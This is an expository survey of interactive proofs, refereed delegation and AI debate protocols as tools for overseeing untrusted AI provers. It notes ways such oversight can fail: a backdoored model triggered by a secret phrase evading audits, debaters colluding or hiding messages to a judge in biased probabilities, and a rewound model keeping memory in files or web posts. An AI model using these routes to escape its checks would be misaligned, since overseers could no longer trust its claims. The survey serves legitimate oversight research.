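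The prover does much more work than the verifier. Suppose the claim is that some unknown set of values all occur equally often and no others occur. If there are N possible values, a tester can check this alone with about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 when N is a million. The verifier in an interactive proof needs only 1,000, but the honest prover needs about a million. Herman and Rothblum prove that a prover with far fewer samples could not help. It would learn so little about the distribution that a tester could invent equally convincing messages, so the verifier would have to rely on its own samples. An average is much easier to prove, because the number of samples the prover needs does not grow with the number of possible values.

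Chiesa and Gur showed that even with a prover, a checker needs about √N samples to confirm that all N values are equally likely. But a constant number of samples is enough to confirm that a distribution is far from uniform, as Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Verification of Statistical Properties*. They argue that confirming this is more useful, because nobody pays for a dataset that is indistinguishable from uniform noise.

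A guessing game shows why so few samples are enough. In each of ten rounds, the buyer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the seller a record from the dataset or a value chosen uniformly at random, and the seller has to say which it was. If the dataset is uniform, the seller can only guess, and has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight rounds right. That chance rises to 93 per cent if the dataset is far enough from uniform for the seller to have a 90 per cent chance of being right in each round.

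### What an audit can certify about a model

Many common measures of a model can be computed from averages. Accuracy is an average, and so is the share of answers that judges call harmful. Comparing a model's approval rates for two groups of applicants takes four averages, two for each group. These are the share of all applicants who belong to the group and the share who both belong to it and are approved. If a group is small, its averages must be estimated more precisely, which takes more evaluations. Each certificate covers one fixed model, one source of test items and one rule for judging answers, so an updated model needs a new audit.

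An audit of averages cannot show that a model never fails in a particular way. If the audit has a gap of 1 per cent, a model that reveals a customer's password once in a million conversations looks the same as one that never does.

Narrowing the gap takes many more evaluations, and here the prover no longer helps. A dishonest owner can report that there were no failures, and the auditor will discover the lie only by evaluating an item on which the model fails. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million evaluations without a failure, all made by the auditor. A model just below that rate that handled a billion conversations a day could still fail in nearly 1,000 of them.

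Even three million evaluations test the model only on the kind of input the auditor samples. A model that fails only when a message contains a secret phrase would almost certainly pass the audit, as would the login routine with a secret password.

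## How little must a judge read when two opposed provers argue?

An opponent who knew the secret phrase could expose such a model with a single example. The verifier would only have to send one message containing the phrase and read the reply. Protocols with two opposed provers work this way. One prover defends a claim, the other looks for a mistake and says where it is, and the verifier checks that one place.

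With a single prover, only the verifier looks for errors, which is why a PCP needs an error-correcting format. If an opponent has read the whole proof, the proof can keep its ordinary form, because the opponent can supply the number of the wrong line even if it is the only one among a million.

### Finding the step where two computations diverge

Suppose a customer pays two companies to run the same program for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, and they return different outputs. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how a customer with little computing power can find the right output if at least one company is honest. The method is called *refereed delegation*, and the customer can act as the referee.

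The *state* of a program is everything in its memory and registers after a given step. Both companies start from the same state and finish in different ones, so at some step they must diverge. The customer finds that step by *bisection*:

1. The customer asks both companies for a hash of the state after step 524,288.
2. If the hashes match, the companies diverge somewhere in the second half. If not, they diverge in the first half.
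3. The customer asks about the midpoint of that half, and continues in the same way.

After 20 rounds, one step is left. The companies agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so the customer runs that step and sees who got it wrong. The state may fill many gigabytes, but a single step uses only a few memory cells. If each hash is the root of a hash tree, a company can open just those cells. The 40 hashes the customer receives during the search total 1,280 bytes.

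An honest company wins no matter what the other does, because its account of every step is correct. If both are dishonest, the customer can still show that one is wrong, but may accept the other's false output. If both companies return the same false output, no dispute arises.

Neither company has to write a proof, but the customer pays for the computation twice. The full version of the work, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype that handles Windows programs and worked on commercial cloud servers.

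*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts bisection to the training and running of neural networks. Hashing the state of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after every training step. The companies instead save the state at, say, 20 checkpoints, and in a dispute they rerun only the stretch where their states diverge, with finer checkpoints. This repeats about 5 per cent of the training. Using 100 checkpoints reduces that to 1 per cent, but the saved states take up several terabytes. Once the companies have narrowed the dispute to one training step, they compare hashes for each operation within it, such as a matrix product. The referee recomputes one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

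Bisection goes wrong if two honest companies can get different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result, and different chips use different orders. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Arun and colleagues wrote versions of the common operations that fix the order. This made training a one-billion-parameter model take 67 per cent longer on one type of chip. *TAO* (2025) instead allows each operation a rounding tolerance. It settles the last disputed operation with a theoretical limit on rounding error or, where that limit is too loose, with a committee vote.

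The rollup Arbitrum uses disputes instead of proofs. It posts its results to Ethereum, and they stand unless somebody challenges them within a week. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), Arbitrum's dispute protocol BoLD went live on 12 February 2025, with about $10 billion of assets at stake. An honest party needs to post at most about 60 transactions in a dispute. An attacker could try to outbid those transactions for space on the blockchain until the week is over, so the honest party must be able to get its answers to the referee in time.

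### Choosing the better of two models

A second prover also reduces the work of auditing a model. With a single owner and a gap of 1 percentage point, the auditor had to recheck about 1,200 answers. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), a learner has to choose between two models with the help of two provers, one of whom is honest. The learner may be able to make very few checks. For models that predict how proteins interact, for example, finding the right answer can take a laboratory experiment.

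The learner draws random test items, and for each one both provers report what the right answer is and what each model outputs. If all the reports match, they are correct, because one prover is honest. If they differ anywhere, the learner needs to check only one disputed value and can then rely on the prover who was right about it.

This method still needs a sample large enough to show a difference between the models. Suppose the inputs are 40-bit strings, of which there are about a trillion, and the models disagree on only a million. Those million determine which model is better, but a random sample of all inputs would almost never include one, so the learner has to draw a fair sample from the disagreements alone.

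To make this possible, the provers first establish how many inputs the two models disagree on. One prover states the total and the number in each half of the inputs, say 600,000 and 400,000. If the total is false, the number for at least one half is also false, and the other prover says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds a single input is left. The learner then runs both models on that input.

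The learner draws a disagreement at random by picking a random number up to a million, say 371,204, and asking for the disagreement with that rank in numerical order. The same halving procedure confirms that exactly 371,203 others come before it. About 1/ε² such draws are enough to choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The learner still needs to find the right answer for only one input.

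The provers do most of the computation. If they know nothing about the models beforehand, they have to run both on all trillion inputs. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that when provers can only run the models, every general method requires computation that grows exponentially with the length of the input. The provers can be fast in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known bits of its input.

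### Debate query complexity

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how much the judge has to read.

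Let f be a function that gives the right answer, 0 or 1, for every input of n bits. One prover, Alice, argues that the answer is 0, and the other, Bob, argues that it is 1. They take turns writing bits. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, and decides by a fixed rule that uses no randomness. The protocol is valid if, on every input, the prover who is right can win however the other plays. The *debate query complexity* of f is the smallest number of bits that a judge needs to read in any valid protocol, regardless of the transcript's length.

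If a circuit of s gates with two inputs each computes f, then log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The proof uses *cross-examination*:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits: Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if it is the output gate and Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

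If the right answer is 0, Alice writes the true values. Every gate's value then follows from its inputs, the output is 0, and Bob has no incorrect gate to name.

Now suppose the right answer is 1. If Alice writes 1 for the output gate, Bob names that gate. If she writes 0, at least one of her values is false. Bob works through the circuit from the inputs and names the first gate with a false value. That gate's inputs are correct, so its value cannot follow from them.

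For a circuit of 2^20 gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. With the Hadamard proof, the verifier had to read 962 bits for 95 per cent confidence, and the proof was far too long to write down. In cross-examination, the judge always decides correctly if the prover who is right plays well, and Alice's record is only about a million bits long. But Alice still has to write the whole record, and Bob may have to check all of it.

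If the circuit has few layers, the transcript can be much shorter. Suppose AND and OR gates alternate, with an AND gate at the output. An AND gate is 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so Alice points to the input she says is 0. That input comes from an OR gate, which is 1 only if one of its inputs is 1, so Bob points to the one he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which decides the debate. With 20 layers, they write 20 bits, and the judge reads those plus the input bit, 21 in all. Neither writes out the other gates' values, but each has to know which input to point to.

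No protocol can use many fewer bits if f depends on all n bits of its input. The judge has one possible first query, at most two possible second queries (one for each answer to the first), at most four possible third queries, and so on. A judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions over all possible debates. If some input bit is not among them, flipping it doesn't change which prover can force a win, even when it changes the right answer. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, and ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For an input of a million bits, the judge has to read at least 20. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong a third of the time lowers the bound by only about three bits.

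A human judge's effort depends on more than the number of bits read. In a real debate, the equivalent of a gate might be a sentence in a legal argument, and the judge has to understand that sentence and the two claims it relies on.

### Computations too long to write down

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. Such a computation may run for 2^n steps, too many for any prover to write out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that bisection still works. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on the disputed half until, after about n rounds, only one step is in dispute.

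The judge in that debate still reads a transcript of polynomial length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the amount read by having the provers argue about the judge's own calculation. Alice writes a value for every gate of a circuit that computes the verdict from the transcript, and Bob names a faulty gate. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n.

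The converse also holds. A judge who reads O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions, and the provers can skip any round that the judge never looks at. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each answer. Debates with O(log n) queries therefore decide exactly the problems in *PSPACE/poly*, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice table for each input length.

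For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of 63 queries if the judge's circuit has n³ gates, or 10^18 in this case. That is very little reading, though they go further and conclude that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, which the theorem does not show.

A more serious limit is that these theorems allow provers unlimited computing power. An honest Alice must know what the memory contains after 2^(n−1) steps before she can state it. The theorems also assume that one prover always argues for the truth, but two AI systems with similar training might collude or make the same mistake. If one prover is much more capable than the other, it may win with a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so few queries.

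### Debates that depend on human judgment

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, requires the provers to have only realistic computing power. The computation can also query an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle usually stands for human judgment. Alice carries out the whole task in small steps and predicts the human answer wherever the task calls for one. Bob can stop her at a step he disputes, and the judge consults people only about that step.

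People do not always give the same answer, so Alice states a probability for each step, and the judge tests it by asking the question many times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets the number of times at 192 × (150K)² × log 100, where K measures how strongly the outcome depends on small changes in the probabilities. This number does not grow with the length of the task, but even at K = 1 it is about 20 million, far too many for human judges.

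Holland and colleagues are mainly concerned with what else the judge learns. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice can truthfully prove that it is while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is to blame. The verdict is correct, but she has also influenced the judge's view of the cause, which the debate wasn't about.

In this model, Alice conveys a hidden message by shifting each of her T probabilities by a small amount Δ. Her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(2,400K), but the information the judge receives grows in proportion to Δ²T until the judge has the whole message. With shifts that small, Alice needs millions of steps to convey much. A debate in ordinary language probably gives her more freedom, since she can choose which true things to say and in what order.

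Bob can expose a steady bias by averaging over the last W steps. The smallest bias he can detect then shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, but the judge has to check W steps instead of one.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. If she has written a large software change, she has to document why every piece works. In *recursive debate*, she can skip most of this. She divides her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one, and she divides that one in turn. Bob might say that a function returns the wrong value, then dispute one step in Alice's trace of that function, then dispute her account of a library that the step uses. The judge may only have to check which version of the library is installed.

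But Bob has to know which subclaim to dispute. In refereed delegation this is easy, because both companies run the same program and an honest one can compare the two traces. In a debate, Alice chooses the argument, so Bob may be sure that her conclusion is false and still not know where the argument fails. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

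In the standard example, x is the product of two secret primes of 1,000 digits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can quickly disprove this with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor x, and no publicly known method can do that for such a large number.

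Alice does not know which subclaim is false either, but she does not need to. If Bob guesses an interval, she divides it into ten smaller ones. To expose her, he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row, so his chance is about 1 in 10^1000.

### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier task than finding the false subclaim. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in his estimates. She picks a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In each round, she gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

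In the example, Bob knows that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true and Alice's whole argument no chance. Alice has to find a probability of Bob's that is badly wrong, but she does not know the factors. The interval she picks probably contains no factor, so its subclaim is true and Bob's 90 per cent is only 10 points too low. If she divides that interval into ten more, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so obfuscating her argument helps her very little.

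Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose estimates she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. They describe his computing effort as comparable to hers, but their bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. At q = 10 that factor is about a billion, so Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that Bob's strategy exists, but it constructs the strategy using the right answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find it another way.

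An honest Alice can win provided she knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q, so a mathematical proof with many necessary steps is very unstable.

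The first version, from June 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses on average even if her claim is true and both provers know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because Bob can still defeat false claims, and the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. They suggest that provers could write mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It rewards right answers during training, but the judge may still get a particular question wrong.

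### Choosing a subclaim by how much depends on it

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each claim, for the same stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how many of her answers would have to be wrong for her conclusion to be false. If that number is too small, he objects and Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

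Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. A majority is 50, so if her claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not support the assumption. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a paper that does not support it is at least 17 in 66, or about 26 per cent. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single bad one would leave her list short of a majority, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 2 per cent. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

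In general, let 1/ρ be the highest chance Bob can guarantee by choosing the probabilities for his random pick. The number ρ is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. It is about 3.9 for the list of 66 papers and 50 for the list of 50. For Alice's argument about prime factors it is 10, because all ten intervals matter. If the rules limit ρ to 4, Bob can reject that argument without knowing anything about the factors.

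If a debate has d levels and ρ is the limit at each, a false claim leads to a false statement at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d. A person judges that last statement. With three levels of 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 statements at the bottom. At ρ = 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are enough for 95 per cent confidence. If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument, she wins every debate, whatever Bob does.

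Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If nobody can inspect how human judgment produces its answers, Bob and the judge together need a number of questions proportional to ρ^d to find a flaw reliably. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one question if the answers never vary, but then Bob must be able to check all 970,299 statements himself.

An honest Bob in this protocol only measures how sensitive the argument is and makes a random choice, without using any knowledge of which subclaims are false. If there are few enough subclaims for the calculation, the judge's own computer could do both jobs, and the second prover would not be needed.

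## Can human judgment be part of a computation that is checked by sampling?

Methods that let a verifier check a single untrusted prover without much reading usually require the computation to be written as small constraints on a few bits each. Nobody can write such a constraint for a lawyer's opinion of a clause or the result of a web search, so theorists model these steps as questions to an oracle. Debate can handle oracles because the judge consults people only about the step in dispute, but it assumes that one of the two provers argues for the truth. In 2026, several papers worked out when a single untrusted prover is enough.

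### Relativizing proofs

A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for every oracle that both the prover and the verifier can query. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute holds that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this view.

The sumcheck protocol does not relativize. It ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at random numbers, such as x = 5 and y = 7, although the original sum used only the values 0 and 1. If a gate multiplies two bits, the verifier can multiply 5 by 7. But if the gate is a lawyer who reads the clause that a string of bits encodes and answers yes or no, the verifier cannot evaluate the gate, because a string of 5s and 7s does not encode any clause.

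### Why one decisive answer defeats the verifier

In Chen, Kalai and Xi's main example, a language model writes a long legal contract, which is correct only if a lawyer would approve every passage. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses. The computation includes a query to the lawyer about each clause and outputs "correct" if every answer is yes.

Suppose only clause 417 is bad. A cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but answers yes whenever the program queries clause 417. The program then sends the same messages as it would for a flawless contract, which the verifier has to accept. The verifier can detect the difference only by asking the lawyer about clause 417. The messages don't help it choose that clause, because they would be the same whichever clause was bad. By the single-error argument, a verifier that asks the lawyer q questions can therefore find the bad clause with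 probability at most q/1,000.

Cryptography does not help, because the cheating prover does no more work than an honest one and never has to find a hash collision. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for an oracle that gives random answers. No proof system that covers every computation using such an oracle lets the verifier do far less work than the computation takes, even if the verifier can question the prover interactively and the prover has limited computing power.

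### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by covering fewer computations. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the question is whether most of the 1,000 clauses favour the buyer, and 700 do. Reversing the result means changing at least 200 answers, so the computation is robust for any ε below 20 per cent. A prover who claims the opposite must give at least 200 false answers, and 14 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. In general, about 3/ε checks are enough, however many questions the computation involves.

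As in any spot check, the prover must fix its list of answers before the verifier draws the sample. The answers must also belong to the questions that the computation really asks, and must lead to the claimed output. A computer can count 1,000 votes directly, but other computations do a great deal of work between questions. The simplest of the protocols that Chen and colleagues give for robust computations deals with this in three steps:

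1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree built on the list.
2. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation asks these questions and reaches the claimed output when it receives these answers. This step needs no oracle, because the answers are now ordinary data.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and has the prover open them. It puts those questions to the oracle itself and rejects if any answer differs.

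In the second step, the prover has to show that it *knows* a list. Showing only that one exists would mean little, because a root is much shorter than a list and many lists share the same root.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. The checks miss all of these wrong answers with probability at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. The verifier's computing time depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input.

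An honest prover is sure to be accepted only if it gets the same answers from the oracle as the verifier does. But if the oracle is a lawyer, asking about every clause would use up the time that the method is meant to save, so an AI prover would have to predict the answers. If 1 per cent of its predictions were wrong, a verifier that made 300 checks would reject it 95 per cent of the time. As in an audit where the two parties' judges disagree, the verifier can allow some mismatches. With ε at 10 per cent, it could check 100 answers and reject only if five or more differ. It would then reject this honest prover about 0.3 per cent of the time and accept a false output about 2 per cent of the time.

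### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. These use an interactive proof of proximity whose input is the list of questions and answers. The verifier has no copy of the list, so it asks the prover for the entries it samples. It can check an answer by asking the oracle, but it must also check that the prover gave the right question. If the questions depend only on the contract, the prover can prove that a question is right with the 2008 method for layered circuits.

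*Adaptive* questions, which depend on earlier answers, are harder. Suppose a lawyer first decides whether the word "affiliate" in clause 2 covers subsidiaries, and the computation uses this answer to choose what to ask about clause 80. To show that this is the right question, the prover needs another proof about the earlier answers. A proof of proximity shows only that *some* list close to the true one leads to this question. That is too weak, because the questions along the way may not be robust even if the final output is. Changing the answer about "affiliate" could change every later question. The prover could therefore wait to see which entries the verifier requests and then choose whichever nearby list suits it.

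To prevent this, the prover starts by sorting the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. It then sends a *checksum*, or short summary, of each level's list. Every later proof must be about lists that match these checksums.

The checksum records how far a list is from satisfying the rules of a Reed–Solomon code, and two lists have the same checksum only if their difference is a codeword. If two different lists each differ from a third in at most ρ places, they differ from each other in at most 2ρ. When every non-zero codeword has at least 2ρ + 1 non-zero entries, the difference between the two lists can't be a codeword, so their checksums differ. At most one list within ρ places of the third therefore has a given checksum, and the prover is bound to that list. It may include some false answers, but too few to change a robust output.

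These checksums are much longer than a hash. For a million questions and an ε of 1 per cent, the prover may change 10,000 answers, so a checksum needs about 20,000 numbers. The later proofs also get longer as the number of levels and the depth of the circuit grow. The lawyer still answers only about d/ε questions for d levels, ignoring smaller factors, but the verifier's computer does far more work than it would with a hash tree.

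### Oracles that follow a polynomial

Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. For example, an oracle might square numbers modulo 101, and a computation might send it the questions 2 and then 5. The prover finds a polynomial for the questions, G(z) = 3z − 1, with G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5, and one for the answers, F(z) = (3z − 1)², with F(1) = 4 and F(2) = 25. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation reaches its output with these questions and answers.

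The verifier then picks a random number u, has the prover open G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the square of G(u). If the prover had recorded the second answer as 24, its polynomial F would differ from the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two places, so changing one answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere, as in an error-correcting code. The false answer would therefore go undetected with probability at most 2/101. A realistic system draws its numbers from a far larger range, so a single question to the oracle is enough.

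The oracle must be able to answer at u, a point that the computation probably never queries. A lawyer acting as the oracle has no low-degree extension that would supply this answer. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, since any database has such an extension, but someone would have to supply its values, and each value depends on the whole database.

### Rewinding the prover

The hash tree stops the prover from changing its answers to suit the verifier's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same without cryptography when the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls. In this method, called a *rewindable interactive proof*, the verifier saves the model's state and restores it between questions.

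Suppose the model has computed a long encoded proof but has not sent it. The verifier saves the model's state and requests the symbol at position 12. It then restores the saved state and requests the symbol at position 9,041, so the second answer cannot depend on the first request. The saved state must include the source of any random choices the model makes, so that each answer depends only on that state and the position requested. The answers for all positions then form a single fixed string, as if the model had written the proof down in advance.

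The soundness error is the same as for a written proof, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The older remedy of repeating a question to a separate replica of the prover is weaker, because if the verifier makes q queries and repeats a randomly chosen one, its chance of rejecting a false proof can fall by a factor of q.

The prover encodes the claimed oracle answers and the value of every gate in the robust computation. The verifier tests whether this encoding is close to that of a valid record that leads to the claimed output. It then picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random, recovers the question and answer at each with the prover's help, and asks the oracle those questions. If ε is 1 per cent, it asks about 180 questions.

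The main theorem covers a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits. The verifier reads the circuit once and stores a summary that it can reuse for any number of inputs. For each input, it then runs in time about n + m + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and makes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation, plus a term of about 1/ε. A false output passes each run with probability at most 1/3.

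All of this fails if the prover has any memory outside the restored state. A model that can save a file, send a message or write to a shared database could keep a record of the earlier questions. Rewinding an AI agent that uses other programs is therefore safe only if the verifier restores those programs too. The oracle must also have no memory. If the oracle is the web and the model can post to it, the model could store that record there.

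### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and classifies 59.4 per cent of such views correctly. For each of 50 images, the computation queried the classifier on many random views and output whether more than half of the answers matched a given digit. Altering the output would typically have required changing about 31 per cent of the answers, so about 76 checks were enough to bring the soundness error below 2^(−40).

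The times in this table are multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly:

| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries (median) | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier saved computing time only for computations with more than about seven million gates. This comparison understates how much time the protocol could save, because the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance, and each lookup took less than a nanosecond. If a person needed a minute for each answer, the smallest computation would take more than four hours, while answering the verifier's 76 questions would take about an hour and a quarter.

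The experiment does not show that ordinary tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose images for which at least an eighth of the answers could change without affecting the output. They also point out that the verifier did not need the prover, since it could have estimated the majority from about the same number of random views. A prover would be more useful in a close vote. If 51 per cent of the answers are yes, a prover who falsely claims a no majority must give false answers to more than 1 per cent of the questions, which about 300 checks detect. Without a prover, the verifier would need a random sample of nearly 7,000 answers to be as sure. The protocol is also useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

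In a separate test on a computation with no oracle, rewinding made the prover about twice as fast as Flock, a recent SNARG built on the same underlying proof. The prover had nothing to hash and did not have to finish encoding parts the verifier never requested. With a live verifier, 40 bits of security were also enough, compared with Flock's 128. These comparisons leave out the work of saving and restoring the prover, although each restore of a real model means copying its state.

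### Certificates that anyone can check

A rewindable proof convinces only the person who controls the prover's machine, but a company might prefer to publish a certificate that any customer or regulator can check. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, prove that robustness is not enough to provide such a certificate if the verifier's program is public and uses no randomness, the system's public parameters are shorter than the input, and the verifier makes far fewer oracle queries than the computation does.

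Their counterexample is a simple majority vote. It starts with an oracle that always answers yes and an honest proof that the majority of its answers are yes. Anyone can run the public verifier on this proof and see which few queries it makes to the oracle. A second oracle answers yes to those queries and no to all others. Given the same proof, the verifier gets the same answers and accepts, although nearly all of the second oracle's answers are no.

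So far, the attacker has chosen the oracle after seeing the public parameters, but a real oracle exists before the parameters do. Because the parameters are short, Goldwasser and Kalai can assign a different input to each possible parameter string and prepare the oracle's answers for that input in advance. Once the parameters are known, the attacker makes a false claim about the matching input. The verifier might also ask the oracle about other inputs, so Goldwasser and Kalai alter the answers for only a sparse, randomly chosen set of inputs, which the verifier is unlikely to ask about. Making the proofs longer does not prevent the attack.

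The oracle in this proof is contrived because, unlike lawyers' opinions, it is built around the verifier's program. A more ordinary problem arises if a hash of the proof chooses which answers to check, because a cheat can then keep changing the proof offline until the hash selects only true answers. If 10 per cent of the answers are false, 29 checks give 95 per cent confidence of catching a prover that gets only one attempt. Forcing a cheat to make about 2^128 attempts takes 842 checks, and each may require a human judgment.

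Goldwasser and Kalai offer a version for robust computations in which the verifier holds a secret key that determines which answers it checks. The prover can update its proof after every step, for example as a conversation with an AI system continues, but only someone with the key can check the proof.

### Signed answers

Their other solution is an oracle that signs each answer with a digital signature that anybody can verify but only the oracle can produce. The prover then gives a short proof that it ran the computation correctly and has a valid signature for every answer. The verifier does not have to query the oracle, and the computation does not have to be robust, because even one false answer would require a forged signature.

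Signatures can also protect confidential data. An employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records on which a doctor would base that judgment. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that such proofs are impossible in general with unsigned oracles, even if the verifier may run for much longer than the computation itself, and that adding an opposing prover does not help.

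In a simplified version of the argument, a drug company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A company with no such molecule could pick a molecule at random and run the honest prover's program as if the laboratory had reported a pass for every test. The verifier can catch this only by having that molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. A verifier that could reliably catch the cheat would therefore learn an honest company's secret. The proof models the test results as independent random bits.

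If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a signed pass for every test. This requires only collision-resistant hash functions and a laboratory that signs genuine results and keeps its key private.

Signatures reduce the verifier's work but not the oracle's. A lawyer still has to read and sign all 1,000 clauses before anyone can prove that a lawyer approved them, so checking one contract takes as many human judgments as before. Signing is worthwhile if many people rely on the same review, or if the oracle is a database that can sign answers automatically.

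### A contract with one decisive clause

Reducing that number therefore depends on robustness, but the contract example that Chen and colleagues start from is not robust. Suppose only one of the 1,000 clauses is bad, because it lets the supplier cancel without notice. Changing one answer changes the verdict, so ε has to be below 0.1 per cent. The protocol then requires more than 2,000 checks for 1,000 clauses. A verifier that used a mistaken ε of 10 per cent and made 30 checks would find the bad clause only 3 per cent of the time.

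Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because human judgment is unreliable, so a result that depends on a few answers means little. This argument is good when reviewers disagree, but every lawyer might object to the cancellation clause. The verdict would then depend on one reliable answer, because the contract depends on that clause.

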